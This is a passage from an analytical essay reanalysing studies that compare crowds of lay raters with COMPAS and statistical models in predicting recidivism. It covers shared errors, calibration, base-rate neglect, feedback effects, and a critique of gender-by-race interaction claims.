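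A simple model comes close to the real figures. Suppose each vignette suggests one answer, that 80 percent of raters give that answer, and that it is right for 67 percent of defendants. A single rater will be right about 60 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.67 + 0.20 × 0.33). A majority vote of 20 people will almost always pick the suggested answer, so it will be right about 67 percent of the time. A vote of 2,000 people would be no more accurate, because pooling removes the lapses of individual raters but not mistakes that most of them share.

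The 80 percent in this model is realistic. Tan and colleagues found that, on average, 80 percent of the raters who judged a defendant agreed. If raters were 62 percent accurate and judged independently, the average majority would be less than two-thirds.

Statisticians measure the loss from shared errors with the effective number of votes:

Effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of raters and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two raters' errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average and gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the correlated ones. That number is *n* when ρ is 0, because the raters' errors are unrelated, and falls to 1 when ρ is 1, because all raters are wrong about the same defendants.

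With 20 raters and a ρ of 0.3, the effective number of independent votes is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or 3.0. With a thousand raters it would rise only to 3.3, and it can't exceed 1/ρ however large the crowd.

Two published figures are enough to estimate ρ for this experiment. A yes or no answer amounts to a probability of 1 or 0, so the raters' average Brier score equals their error rate, 0.38. Bansak reports a Brier score of 0.240 for the pooled vote shares. The difference, 0.14, is the average of *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of raters who said yes about a defendant. Two raters therefore disagreed about the same defendant 2 × 0.14 × 20/19 of the time, or about 29 percent. Independent raters with the same accuracy would have disagreed 2 × 0.62 × 0.38 of the time, or 47 percent. The correlation is one minus the ratio of the first rate to the second, or about 0.37.

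The twenty raters were therefore equivalent to 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.37), or about 2.5, independent raters. Two independent raters would be right 62 percent of the time, with ties split, and three would be right 68 percent of the time, so the crowd's 67 percent is roughly what the formula implies. The match can only be rough because the formula describes how much an average varies and doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

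Some of the shared error comes from raters' mistaken beliefs, but much of it comes from missing information. Statistical models that Bansak trained on the same seven facts were right between 65 and 71 percent of the time. Dressel told Pacific Standard that no classifier the team tried, simple or complex, could get past 65 percent. The crowd's accuracy was already close to the best anyone has achieved with these vignettes. Adding another twenty raters would not have raised it, though giving them longer descriptions might have.

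The second wave supports this. Tan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the two waves' pooled scores, although different people had voted and only one group knew the defendants' race. The pooled judgement was therefore very consistent, so a new crowd would repeat most of the same mistakes.

### Weighting raters with the Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote counts a careless rater's answer as much as a careful one's. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for weighting raters when nobody knows the right answers. It estimates the raters' error rates and the true labels in turn:

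1. Make a first guess at the labels. The share of raters who said yes can serve as the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Treat those guesses as if they were the truth, and estimate how often each rater says yes when the answer is yes and how often when it is no. Estimate how common each answer is overall.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of a yes for each case. Answers from raters with low error rates now carry more weight.
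4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose that yes and no are equally common. Rater A says yes in 80 percent of cases where the true answer is yes and in 30 percent where it is no. Raters B and C are less reliable, and for each of them these rates are 60 and 40 percent. A says yes about a defendant, and B and C say no. If the true answer is yes, the probability of these three answers is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.128. If the true answer is no, it is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.108. The probability that the true answer is yes is therefore 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.108), or 54 percent. The method's result is yes, whereas a majority vote would give no.

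Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if the raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. When errors are shared, the method goes wrong in two ways. First, it counts conformity as skill. Suppose 16 of 20 raters say that the 22-year-old with six convictions will reoffend, and he does not. The method has no access to arrest records, so it treats the majority as probably right and lowers its estimate of the other four raters' accuracy. If those four keep disagreeing with the majority, their answers will count for less, even if they are the best forecasters in the group.

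Treating the votes as independent also makes the pooled estimate far too confident. If yes and no are equally common and every rater is 62 percent accurate, a 16–4 vote gives a 99.7 percent probability of a yes. But if the 20 votes carry only as much information as 2.5 independent votes, the 12-vote lead is equivalent to a lead of 1.5, and the probability is closer to 68 percent.

The method works better against carelessness, since people who click at random do not all make the same mistakes. How much it could have helped here depends on how much the raters differed in skill. Bansak reports that individual accuracy in the first wave ranged from 38 to 80 percent and warns against relying on any single rater. The warning is fair, but the range is weak evidence of differences in skill because each rater judged only 50 defendants. If all 400 raters had been equally good, luck alone would have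 spread their scores from roughly 42 to 82 percent. The mean of 62 percent was slightly below the median of 64, which hints at a small group of weak or careless raters. There is less sign of outstanding forecasters whose answers deserved extra weight.

The outcomes in this experiment were known, so a researcher could have weighted raters by their actual record instead of guessing how skilled they were. But 50 cases would have given only a rough estimate of each rater's skill.

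### Vote shares as probabilities

Courts often need more than a yes-or-no answer. A judge may be choosing between jail, supervised release and release without conditions, and the right cutoff depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Bansak therefore tested how well the crowd's vote shares worked as probabilities.

He compared them with two kinds of statistical model that used the same seven facts. Logistic regression adds up weighted risk factors and converts the total into a probability. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. The table shows the crowd's results with race hidden, alongside 95 percent intervals for the models. The intervals come from testing each model 1,000 times, each time on a different random set of 1,000 defendants.

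| | Pooled crowd | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 65.0–70.3% | 65.7–71.0% |
| AUC | 0.709 | 0.694–0.751 | 0.705–0.764 |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 18.1–25.5% | 20.9–28.5% |
| False negative rate | 33.8% | 40.3–49.9% | 35.6–44.5% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.240 | 0.203–0.222 | 0.196–0.217 |

The crowd's accuracy and AUC fall within the models' range. Bansak also ran a version that always tested the models on the same 1,000 defendants the crowd judged, and there the crowd fell just below the models' intervals on both measures. Those intervals reflect only changes in the training data, so they do not show that the models would also do better on another 1,000 defendants. The differences in false positive and false negative rates do not show that either one predicts better, because moving the cut point lowers one rate and raises the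 other.

The crowd clearly does worse on the Brier score. Its 0.240 is barely better than the score of about 0.25 from giving every defendant a 45 percent chance of a new arrest, the rate in the full dataset. Bansak attributes this to overconfidence, since too many vote shares were close to 0 or 1. The votes are this lopsided because raters tend to judge cases alike. A vote share measures how many people lean towards an answer, so if everybody sees a 60 percent risk, the vote can easily be 18 to 2. A court that mistook that vote for a 90 percent risk, and jailed everyone above 80 percent, would jail people it did not mean to jail.

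Overconfidence is easier to correct than poor ranking. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that moving every vote share a little under halfway towards the overall mean would lower the crowd's Brier score to about 0.215, close to the models' scores. Working out how far to move the shares requires recorded outcomes as well as the votes. Bansak doubts that the shares rank defendants well enough for such a correction, because groups with higher vote shares sometimes had lower arrest rates. With only 1,000 defendants in ten groups, some of those reversals may be noise.

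These results concern statistical models in general. Bansak did not test COMPAS and says his analysis neither refutes nor supports the criticism of it. The crowd and COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well, with AUCs of 0.71 for the crowd and 0.70 for COMPAS, according to Tan and colleagues.

### Combining the crowd with COMPAS

Two forecasters with the same accuracy can be wrong about different people, so combining their predictions might be more accurate than using either alone. Dartmouth College reports that the crowd and COMPAS gave the same prediction for 69.2 percent of defendants. Tan and colleagues checked which predictions were correct for each defendant. They counted a tied vote as a prediction of reoffending, so their figures differ slightly from the original figures.

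| | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0% |
| Only COMPAS right | 16.2% |
| Only the crowd right | 15.9% |
| Both wrong | 18.9% |

Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would be right about 81 percent of the time, a large potential gain over 65 percent. But the table also shows that the two share errors. Both were wrong on 19 percent of defendants, compared with the roughly 12 percent expected if their mistakes were independent.

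The disagreements between the crowd and COMPAS were real differences in judgement. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.52, and noise in the votes can explain very little of the gap because a second crowd reproduced the first one's scores almost exactly.

Tan and colleagues then trained models to exploit the differences between the crowd and COMPAS, focusing on the roughly one-third of defendants about whom the two disagreed. For these defendants, COMPAS's scores alone had an AUC of 0.49, no better than random ranking, and the crowd's had 0.56. The best model combined both scores with the facts about the defendant and reached 0.60. Leaving out COMPAS lowered this to 0.59, a difference well within the margin of error of about 0.07.

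The likely reason is that the crowd and the tool both relied heavily on age and the number of earlier offences. They did well when those facts clearly suggested one outcome. Defendants whom both correctly predicted would reoffend were 30 years old on average and had 7.9 earlier offences. Those whom both correctly predicted would not were about 41 and had 0.34. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that distinguished the defendants both got wrong from the rest.

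This is weak evidence about whether combining human and algorithmic predictions would improve decisions in court. The sample was small enough that it could have missed a modest gain, and the raters had less information about each defendant than COMPAS used. A judge who has spoken to the defendant has information that COMPAS lacks, and so might make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues suggest testing judges for this reason, though they warn that extra information can also make decisions worse.

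### How much of the claim survives

The crowd's pooled votes correctly predicted the outcomes for 670 defendants and COMPAS did so for 652, and the two disagreed on 308. With that much disagreement, the 95 percent interval for the crowd's lead in accuracy runs from about −1.6 to +5.2 percentage points. COMPAS is therefore unlikely to be much better than a crowd of twenty at yes-or-no predictions from these vignettes, though this does not prove that the two are equally accurate.

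The claim is wrong if "people" means individuals. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that COMPAS beat individual raters by a statistically significant margin, which the original paper played down. In court, one judge normally decides a defendant's risk, so the average individual score of 62 percent is in that respect a closer comparison than the pooled score of 67 percent, although a crowd rater is a poor substitute for a judge in most other ways.

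Holsinger and colleagues also question whether the raters were really laypeople. The task's title was "Predicting Crime", which may have attracted people with an interest or training in the subject, and nobody asked about their background. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, later recruited people on Prolific who said they had served on a jury, and had them judge 200 of the same defendants. The 20 whose answers they kept averaged 62.4 percent accuracy, almost the same as the original raters. This makes the concern less worrying because, although the group was small, its members came from another platform and were selected differently.

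The crowd's errors were split between Black and white defendants in much the same way as COMPAS's, so replacing the tool with this crowd would not have removed the gap that ProPublica criticized. This similarity does not show whether either set of errors is fair.

Dressel and Farid found that a simple formula using only age and number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS. That is a good reason to ask what a court gains from a secret tool with 137 inputs. But the results do not justify the broadest conclusion, that they "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction". The formula is itself an algorithm, and it is cheaper and easier to inspect than either COMPAS or a crowd. Bansak's models, which used the same seven facts as the crowd, also gave better probabilities than the crowd did.

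Older research is also mixed. Tan and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which statistical predictions were on average 10 percent more accurate than human ones. The three studies in the review that measured accuracy in predicting recidivism found people and statistical methods about equally accurate, which is consistent with the 2018 result.

However, the result came from conditions that favoured the raters. Holsinger and colleagues note that the vignettes contained almost only good predictors of reoffending, whereas a real case file also includes facts about family, health and money that may mislead. The running feedback may also have taught raters what to look for. Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment under similar conditions, but found that algorithms often did better than people under other conditions and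 on other data.

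## How feedback, base rates and case information change the crowd's accuracy

Lin and colleagues varied three conditions that had favoured Dressel and Farid's raters: feedback after every case, a nearly even split between people who did and did not reoffend, and short vignettes. On the original data, the raters were about as accurate as the algorithms even without feedback. On three other datasets they were less accurate than the algorithms, especially without feedback.

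### The experiment

The 645 raters came from Mechanical Turk and judged 50 people each, which produced 32,250 answers. The cases came from four datasets:

| Dataset | People | Outcome to predict | Share with that outcome | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broward County, any crime | 1,000 | New arrest | 48% | Short |
| Broward County, violent crime | 1,000 | New arrest for a violent crime | 11% | Short |
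| A midwestern state | 311 | New arrest | 29% | Short or long |
| A southwestern state | 1,954 | Return to prison or jail | 9% | Short or long |

The first two datasets contain the same thousand defendants and differ only in the outcome. The researchers had scores from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) for people in the other two. The LSI-R is a risk assessment tool that covers ten areas, including criminal history, friends and substance use.

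Raters were randomly assigned to groups with or without feedback after each case. In the LSI-R datasets, they were also randomly assigned to read short or long vignettes. The short ones gave only age, gender and number of past arrests. The long ones gave age, gender and a sentence on each of the ten areas, such as one about a drinking problem that interferes with work. In total, there were twelve groups of 48 to 60 raters.

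The instructions repeatedly stated the base rate, the share of the group that reoffended. Raters gave a probability on a 30-point scale, and the researchers counted anything above 50 percent as a prediction of reoffending. The researchers scored only the last ten answers from raters who received feedback, because these raters were still learning during the earlier ones.

### Feedback and rare outcomes

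The table shows accuracy on the two Broward County datasets. The bottom row is the score from predicting that nobody will reoffend.

| | Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | New violent arrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Raters without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
| "No" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

On the original data, raters without feedback did almost as well as raters with it. The 64 percent figure comes from only 480 answers, so the two-point gap has a margin of error of nearly five points either way and could easily be due to chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the crowd's good performance in 2018 "likely an artefact of study design" and attribute it to the feedback. These figures don't support that explanation for the original data.

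Feedback helped far more with violent crime, raising accuracy by 23 percentage points. Without it, raters made about 400 mistakes per thousand answers. Only 110 defendants in a thousand had a new violent arrest, so at least 290 of those mistakes were false alarms. This means raters wrongly predicted a violent arrest for at least about a third of the 890 defendants who had none.

The raters had been told the base rate and had a financial reason to use it, because their bonus depended on the Brier score. Anyone who chose 12 percent for every defendant would have been right 89 percent of the time without reading the vignettes.

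One plausible explanation for the contrast between the two datasets is that raters start out expecting about half of the people they read about to reoffend, which is right for the original data but badly wrong for violent crime. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, found something similar when 531 Mechanical Turk workers judged people sentenced in Pennsylvania. The workers' average estimate of the chance of a new arrest within three years was 50 percent, and the actual rate was 42 percent. They overestimated it even though they had received feedback on the first 14 cases and had seen an algorithm's estimates for the rest.

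Lin and colleagues' raters who received feedback became less likely to predict reoffending as the session went on. They learned from the cases that most of these people were not arrested again, which they had not learned from the stated percentage. But 50 cases contain only five or six violent arrests on average, and the raters did not improve fast enough to catch up with COMPAS. The logistic regression had a large advantage because it was trained on the outcomes of 6,214 other defendants.

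### Why a stated base rate is not enough

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to a known base rate. In a classic problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read a description of a man drawn from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers and estimate the chance that he is an engineer. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a recent version of this problem. The average answer was 52 percent when the group had 30 engineers and 68 percent when it had 70.

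Those people used the base rate, but gave it too little weight. Going from 30 engineers out of 100 to 70 multiplies the odds that someone is an engineer by about 5.4, from 3:7 to 7:3. Someone who answers 52 percent in the first case should therefore answer about 86 percent in the second.

Feedback doesn't always correct the error. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave people a problem equivalent to a medical test that is right 80 percent of the time, for a disease that 15 percent of people have. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is

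(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 41 percent

Participants' average answer started at 64 percent and fell only to 54 percent after 200 rounds, even though they saw the true state after each round. People who had the same feedback but did not know the base rate or the test's accuracy ended closer to the truth, at 46 percent.

This is probably because people who think they have solved a problem pay less attention to evidence that they haven't. When the researchers told participants after the first round that their answer was wrong, the final average was 43 percent. A running summary of past results also helped, bringing the average to 44 percent for people who knew the numbers and 41 percent for those who did not.

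Lin and colleagues' raters had also been told the base rate and saw only one result at a time, so a summary of results might have taught them more than case-by-case feedback did. The comparison with the laboratory problem is loose, since that problem stayed the same for 200 rounds while every defendant was different.

Feedback can also teach the wrong base rate. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who label medical images online. In every condition, 20 percent of the images to be labelled showed blast cells, which are a sign of cancer. The researchers varied how common these cells were in a separate set of images that came with feedback. When half of the feedback images showed blast cells, people missed fewer of them in the images they were labelling. A crowd trained on practice cases with an even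 split of outcomes could therefore do badly on a population where the outcome is rare.

The medical results also show that people do not always overestimate rare events. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed, students knew that only 10 percent of the images in a block showed blast cells, and they missed 51 percent of those images. Lin and colleagues' raters made the opposite mistake and overestimated a rare event. The tasks differ in many ways, but one possible reason is that people associate a criminal record with danger, while students have no similar association with a picture of a cell. Researchers therefore can't assume that a crowd will err in a particular direction on a new task.

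Pooling answers can make errors like these worse when most raters share them. Taking the majority of seven students' answers raised the miss rate at 10 percent prevalence, because the average student missed slightly more than half of the blast cells. Lin and colleagues' accuracy figures are for individual raters, so a majority vote might have removed some scattered false alarms, but not those that most raters shared.

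### What accuracy hides

COMPAS was 89 percent accurate in predicting violent crime, the same accuracy as predicting "no" for everyone. Predicting "no" for everyone would miss all 110 people with a new violent arrest and would not help a court decide whom to supervise. COMPAS may still separate higher-risk from lower-risk defendants, but its accuracy figure is not evidence that it does.

Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret. A rater could rank all 1,000 defendants perfectly by risk but state probabilities that are too high, so that the top 400 are above 50 percent. This rater would flag all 110 people who go on to be arrested, along with 290 who do not, and so would be right only 71 percent of the time despite a perfect AUC of 1. The crowd's 60 percent accuracy therefore shows that its estimates were too high, but not how well it could tell defendants apart.

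The problem is smaller when the outcome is common. On the original data, answering "no" for everyone is 52 percent accurate, so raters who reach 62 percent have clearly used the vignettes. But this comparison is necessary even when a dataset is fairly balanced. The Pennsylvania raters' yes-or-no answers were 57.6 percent accurate, while answering "no" for everyone would have been 58 percent accurate, because 42 percent of the people they judged were arrested again.

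### Probabilities and yes-or-no answers

Converting a probability into a yes or a no at 50 percent, as Lin and colleagues did, can produce a different answer from the one the rater would have given. Fogliato and colleagues asked raters for both kinds of answer. Raters who put the chance of a new arrest below 50 percent still predicted an arrest in 26 percent of those cases. Only about a third of the raters always followed the 50 percent rule, although following it would have maximized their expected bonus. Most had no consistent cutoff.

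The choice of method barely changed the raters' accuracy but had a large effect on the kinds of mistake they made:

| | Raters' own yes-or-no answers | Probabilities converted at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| False positive rate | 49.2% | 40.8% |
| False negative rate | 32.0% | 40.4% |

This matters most when researchers compare a crowd's errors with a tool's. Changing only the form of the question shifted the crowd's false positive rate by more than eight points, so a tool with a rate of 45 percent would look less harsh than the crowd under one form of the question and harsher under the other.

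Fogliato and colleagues criticize the conversion in Lin and colleagues' study for this reason, but the conversion probably did not cause the crowd's poor result on violent crime. If the raters in that study resembled the Pennsylvania ones, they would have predicted even more arrests in their own yes-or-no answers. Most of those extra predictions would have been wrong because violent arrests were so rare.

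### Longer case descriptions

In the LSI-R datasets, giving raters longer vignettes about each person barely changed their accuracy or AUC. The extra information also barely changed the logistic regression's accuracy, but it improved the model's AUC. Few people in these datasets had an estimated risk above 50 percent, so the best yes-or-no prediction was almost always "no", even with the extra information. That information helped the model rank the large group below 50 percent by risk, which raises AUC but not accuracy.

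Lin and colleagues also measured ranking in a way closer to a practical decision. Suppose an agency can supervise only half of its people and picks those who seem riskiest. The table shows the share of all reoffenders who would be in that half. Random selection would capture 50 percent. The figures come from the long vignettes and from raters who got no feedback.

| | Southwestern state (base rate 9%) | Midwestern state (base rate 29%) |
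|---|---|---|
| Raters | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 66% |

In the southwestern data, about 176 of the 1,954 people returned to prison or jail. Choosing by the raters' estimates would have put about 102 of them under supervision, compared with 130 for the LSI-R, 141 for the regression and 88 for random selection. In the smaller midwestern dataset, the raters trailed the LSI-R by only about five people, so the evidence that they do worse is much weaker there.

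With short vignettes, the raters generally ranked people about as well as the algorithms did. Adding more facts improved the model's rankings, but the raters did about equally well with either version, so the model outperformed them when both had the extra information.

Raters may not know how to weigh a drinking problem against a steady job, while the regression can estimate the weights from recorded outcomes. They may also not have read the cases closely. Pay averaged about $25 an hour and could not exceed $6, so a typical session probably lasted less than 15 minutes, or roughly 17 seconds per case. The Pennsylvania raters took a median of 10 seconds per case. That is little time to absorb ten facts and choose a probability. Raters with a reason to read slowly might make better use of the longer vignettes.

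Lin and colleagues calculated each rater's AUC and averaged the results, whereas the AUC of 0.71 for Dressel and Farid's crowd came from pooled votes. Averaging twenty people's estimates for each case first might have narrowed the gap with the algorithms. Whether feedback improves ranking is also unclear, because this analysis excluded raters who received it. Those raters lowered their estimates as they learned, so an estimate of 40 percent early in the session did not mean the same as one near the end.

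A study in Catalonia gives some support to the finding about long descriptions, but it also shows how much such results depend on the cases. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked Prolific participants to predict violent reoffending from 23 facts about each prisoner. In the first round, the algorithm's AUC was 0.61, about level with the participants' 0.58 to 0.60. The researchers then replaced two of the 14 cases because the first set made the algorithm look worse than it was on the full data. In the second round, the algorithm's AUC was 0.75, and the participants' AUC before any algorithmic help was between 0.58 and 0.65.

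Each participant's AUC also came from just 11 cases, three of them involving people who reoffended, so it was based on 24 pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not. The study had no version with fewer facts, so it cannot show whether the length of the descriptions caused the gap.

Portela and colleagues also compared two ways of expressing risk. Participants who rated prisoners relative to one another had an initial AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.58 for those who gave probabilities. The difference was not statistically significant.

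### Which condition resembles a judge's work

Judges rarely find out quickly whether a prediction was right, and may never find out. They also work from much messier information than a list of seven facts. Long vignettes without feedback are therefore the closest to a courtroom of the conditions Lin and colleagues tested, and in that condition the raters ranked people clearly worse than the algorithms did. The base rate depends on the outcome the judge is worried about. It may be near one half for any new arrest, but it is much lower for violence.

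Even the long vignettes in Lin and colleagues' experiment were easier to use than a real case file, because every fact in them came from a risk assessment tool and was relevant to reoffending. Judges also read police reports and victim statements and see how a defendant behaves in court. Some of this may be useful, but much of it may distract, so the experiment may understate how badly people predict from a full file.

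A judge's training could have the opposite effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than they would have by following an algorithm's recommendations. These judges seemed to pick out useful details, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although the address predicted little. Extra information may therefore help some judges and mislead others, and an average over lay raters cannot show this difference.

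Judges also do more than predict rearrest. In the Pennsylvania data, judges incarcerated 68 percent of people convicted of drug felonies and 21 percent of those convicted of drug misdemeanors, although the two groups were rearrested at almost the same rate (47 and 45 percent). Fogliato and colleagues found that the seriousness of the offence strongly affected judges' decisions but hardly affected the crowd's predictions.

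Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could ask judges to record their risk estimates, then regularly show them how many of the people they rated high-risk were rearrested. The results from Esponda and colleagues suggest that such summaries would work better than scattered news of individual cases. The summaries might correct estimates that are too high overall, but Lin and colleagues expect it would be harder to teach judges to rank defendants better. Because of the selective labels problem, the summaries would also leave out everyone judges had considered too dangerous to release.

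## Race cues and the gender of the rater

Raters who read a vignette don't see the defendant, whereas judges usually do. In the 2018 experiment, the only race cue (anything that signals a person's race) was one word in a paragraph, and it barely changed the crowd's predictions. Mallari and colleagues added photographs to make race more noticeable. Photographs with race labels significantly changed women's predictions but not men's. This is weaker evidence of a gender difference than it looks, because they never tested whether the effect differed between women and men.

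### Two experiments with photographs

The researchers first repeated the original task without race to check their procedure. Individual raters were right 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent in Dressel and Farid's data, and their false positive and false negative rates were also close to the original ones.

In the first main experiment, 1,600 Mechanical Turk workers each judged 50 defendants from the same set of 1,000. One group of 400 saw no information about race, one saw a race label in the text, one saw a photograph, and one saw both. The researchers had no photographs of the real defendants, so they used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection, and matched them to defendants by age, race and gender. They blurred the portraits slightly to make them look less professional. Raters learned only at the end that the photographs showed other people.

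The table gives the percentage of answers that predicted reoffending.

| | No race | Label only | Photograph only | Label and photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters | 54.7 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 53.1 |
| Men | 52.4 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| Women | 56.6 | 57.0 | 56.5 | 54.0 |
| Women judging Black defendants | 63.3 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| Women judging white defendants | 49.3 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 48.8 |

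Neither cue had a significant effect on its own. When given both cues, women predicted reoffending for about 27 of their 50 defendants instead of 28. For each gender, Mallari and colleagues ran a separate Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares several groups by ranking their answers. The four conditions differed significantly for women (p < 0.001) but not for men (p = 0.39).

According to the paper's abstract, raters were less likely to predict reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones. In this experiment they were more likely to predict it for Black defendants, even among women who saw both cues (59.2 percent against 48.8 percent). The two groups had different records, and 57 percent of the Black defendants and 37 percent of the white ones reoffended.

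The abstract's statement fits the second experiment, in which the researchers changed only the race in each profile. They recruited 800 women and 800 men, and each rater judged twenty profiles three times. Each profile appeared once with a Black person's photograph and label, once with a white person's, and once with no label and a blank icon reading "Image Unavailable". The researchers mixed the versions so that they would look like sixty different people.

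| Predicted to reoffend (%) | No race | Shown as white | Shown as Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 52.2 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| Women | 54.8 | 57.0 | 55.7 |

Women predicted reoffending 1.3 percentage points less often when a profile appeared as Black instead of white. The difference for men was 0.5 points. Women's predictions again differed significantly across the three versions, but men's did not (p = 0.09).

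Adding a label and photograph lowered women's predictions in the first experiment but raised them in the second, whichever race the photograph showed. Mallari and colleagues suggest that photographs may humanize defendants, and that in the second experiment this effect may have spilled over to the profiles without photographs. They also suggest that the "Image Unavailable" icon may have changed how raters saw those defendants, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

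### Why two separate tests are not enough

When a result is not significant, the data are reasonably compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a moderate one. Women's and men's results can therefore fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold even if both groups reacted in the same way.

The gap between the p-values can be large. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). Suppose two identical experiments produce p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would dismiss the first result and call the second strong evidence. The two estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, so they differ by 1.53 standard errors. But both estimates are uncertain, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either one. The difference is therefore only 1.1 standard errors from zero (1.53 / √2),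 which chance could easily produce.

This mistake is common. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney (2021), in *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, examined 147 articles that reported data by sex. In 53 of them, researchers claimed that a treatment or another factor affected males and females differently. Only 16 of those articles included a significant test of the difference. In 24, the researchers tested each sex separately and compared the conclusions, as Mallari and colleagues did.

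### The interaction test

The right test puts women and men in one analysis and estimates the difference between their reactions, which statisticians call an interaction. A simple regression for the chance of a "yes" answer is

chance of yes = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × photograph + *b*₂ × woman + *b*₃ × (photograph × woman)

Here "photograph" is 1 if the rater saw a photograph and 0 otherwise, and "woman" is 1 for female raters and 0 for male raters. *b*₁ is the effect of the photograph on men, and *b*₂ is the gap between women and men when there is no photograph. The effect of the photograph on women is *b*₁ + *b*₃, so it affects women and men differently if *b*₃ is not zero.

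In a hypothetical experiment, 800 raters are split evenly by gender, and half of each gender see photographs. The percentage of cases in which a rater says yes has a standard deviation of 15 points across raters. The average for each group of 200 then has a standard error of 15 / √200, or 1.06 points, and the difference between two groups' averages has a standard error of 1.5 points.

| | No photograph | Photograph | Change | p-value |
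|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 53.0% | 52.0% | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Women | 57.0% | 53.5% | −3.5 | 0.02 |

In percentage points, *b*₀ is 53, *b*₁ is −1, *b*₂ is 4 and *b*₃ is −2.5. The standard error of *b*₃ is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1, which gives a p-value of 0.24 and a 95 percent interval from −6.7 to +1.7. Women may have reacted much more strongly than men, or slightly less strongly. The reaction was statistically significant for women and not for men, but these data do not establish a gender difference.

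Testing women and men separately can also miss a real difference between them. If the photograph had lowered women's predictions by 2.5 points and raised men's by 2.5, neither change would have been significant (p = 0.10 for each), but the difference between the two changes would have been (p = 0.02).

### What the published figures can support

Mallari and colleagues write that their work "demonstrated an interaction between gender and race", but their analysis doesn't meet this test. The published percentages allow a rough check.

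In the first experiment, showing both cues instead of neither changed women's predictions by −2.6 points and men's by −0.2, an interaction of −2.4 points. If all 80,000 answers were independent, the 95 percent interval for the interaction would run from about −4.4 to −0.4, which would support a real difference between women and men. The paper's test statistics are close to what this assumption produces, so the researchers seem to have treated every answer as independent. But each rater gave 50 answers, and a generally suspicious rater is suspicious in all of them. If raters' tendency to say yes varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would widen to between −5.8 and +1.0. The drop among women would also fail to meet the paper's significance threshold of 0.008 for comparing pairs of conditions.

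The finding that the cues worked only together requires a test of whether their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The combination lowered predictions by 2.9 points more than that sum for women and by 1.7 points more for men. These figures are much closer than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

The second experiment suits the question better because each rater judged every version of a profile, so differences in raters' general suspicion cancel out. Between the Black and white versions, women's predictions changed by 0.8 points more than men's. The paper reports that raters' answers across versions agreed 75 percent of the time on average, which implies an interval of roughly −1.7 to +0.1 for this gender difference. The interval includes zero, so the result suggests a difference but does not establish one.

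The evidence is stronger when the white version is compared with the version without race. Women's predictions rose by 2.2 points and men's by 0.7, and the interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 to 2.4. In the first experiment, however, the cues lowered women's predictions relative to men's. Women may well respond more to how a profile is presented, but the direction of their response differed between two versions of the same task.

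All these intervals are approximations from rounded figures. A regression on the individual answers, with terms for each rater and each defendant, would give a more reliable result.

The paper repeats the same mistake with the race of the defendants. It reports that the cues made women less likely to predict reoffending only for Black defendants. But predictions for defendants of other races fell by 3.0 points, not far from the 4.1 points for Black defendants. That group had only 93 people, too few for a drop of this size to be significant.

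### Possible explanations

If women do react more strongly, it may be because they pay more attention to faces. Mallari and colleagues cite research on political candidates in which favourable pictures influenced women more and unfavourable ones influenced men more. However, women who saw a photograph without a label gave almost the same answers as women who saw neither cue. Attention to the face alone cannot explain that, unless women needed the label to be clear about the person's race. The researchers suggest that race can be hard to judge from a photograph. They could have checked this by asking raters afterwards what race they thought each defendant was.

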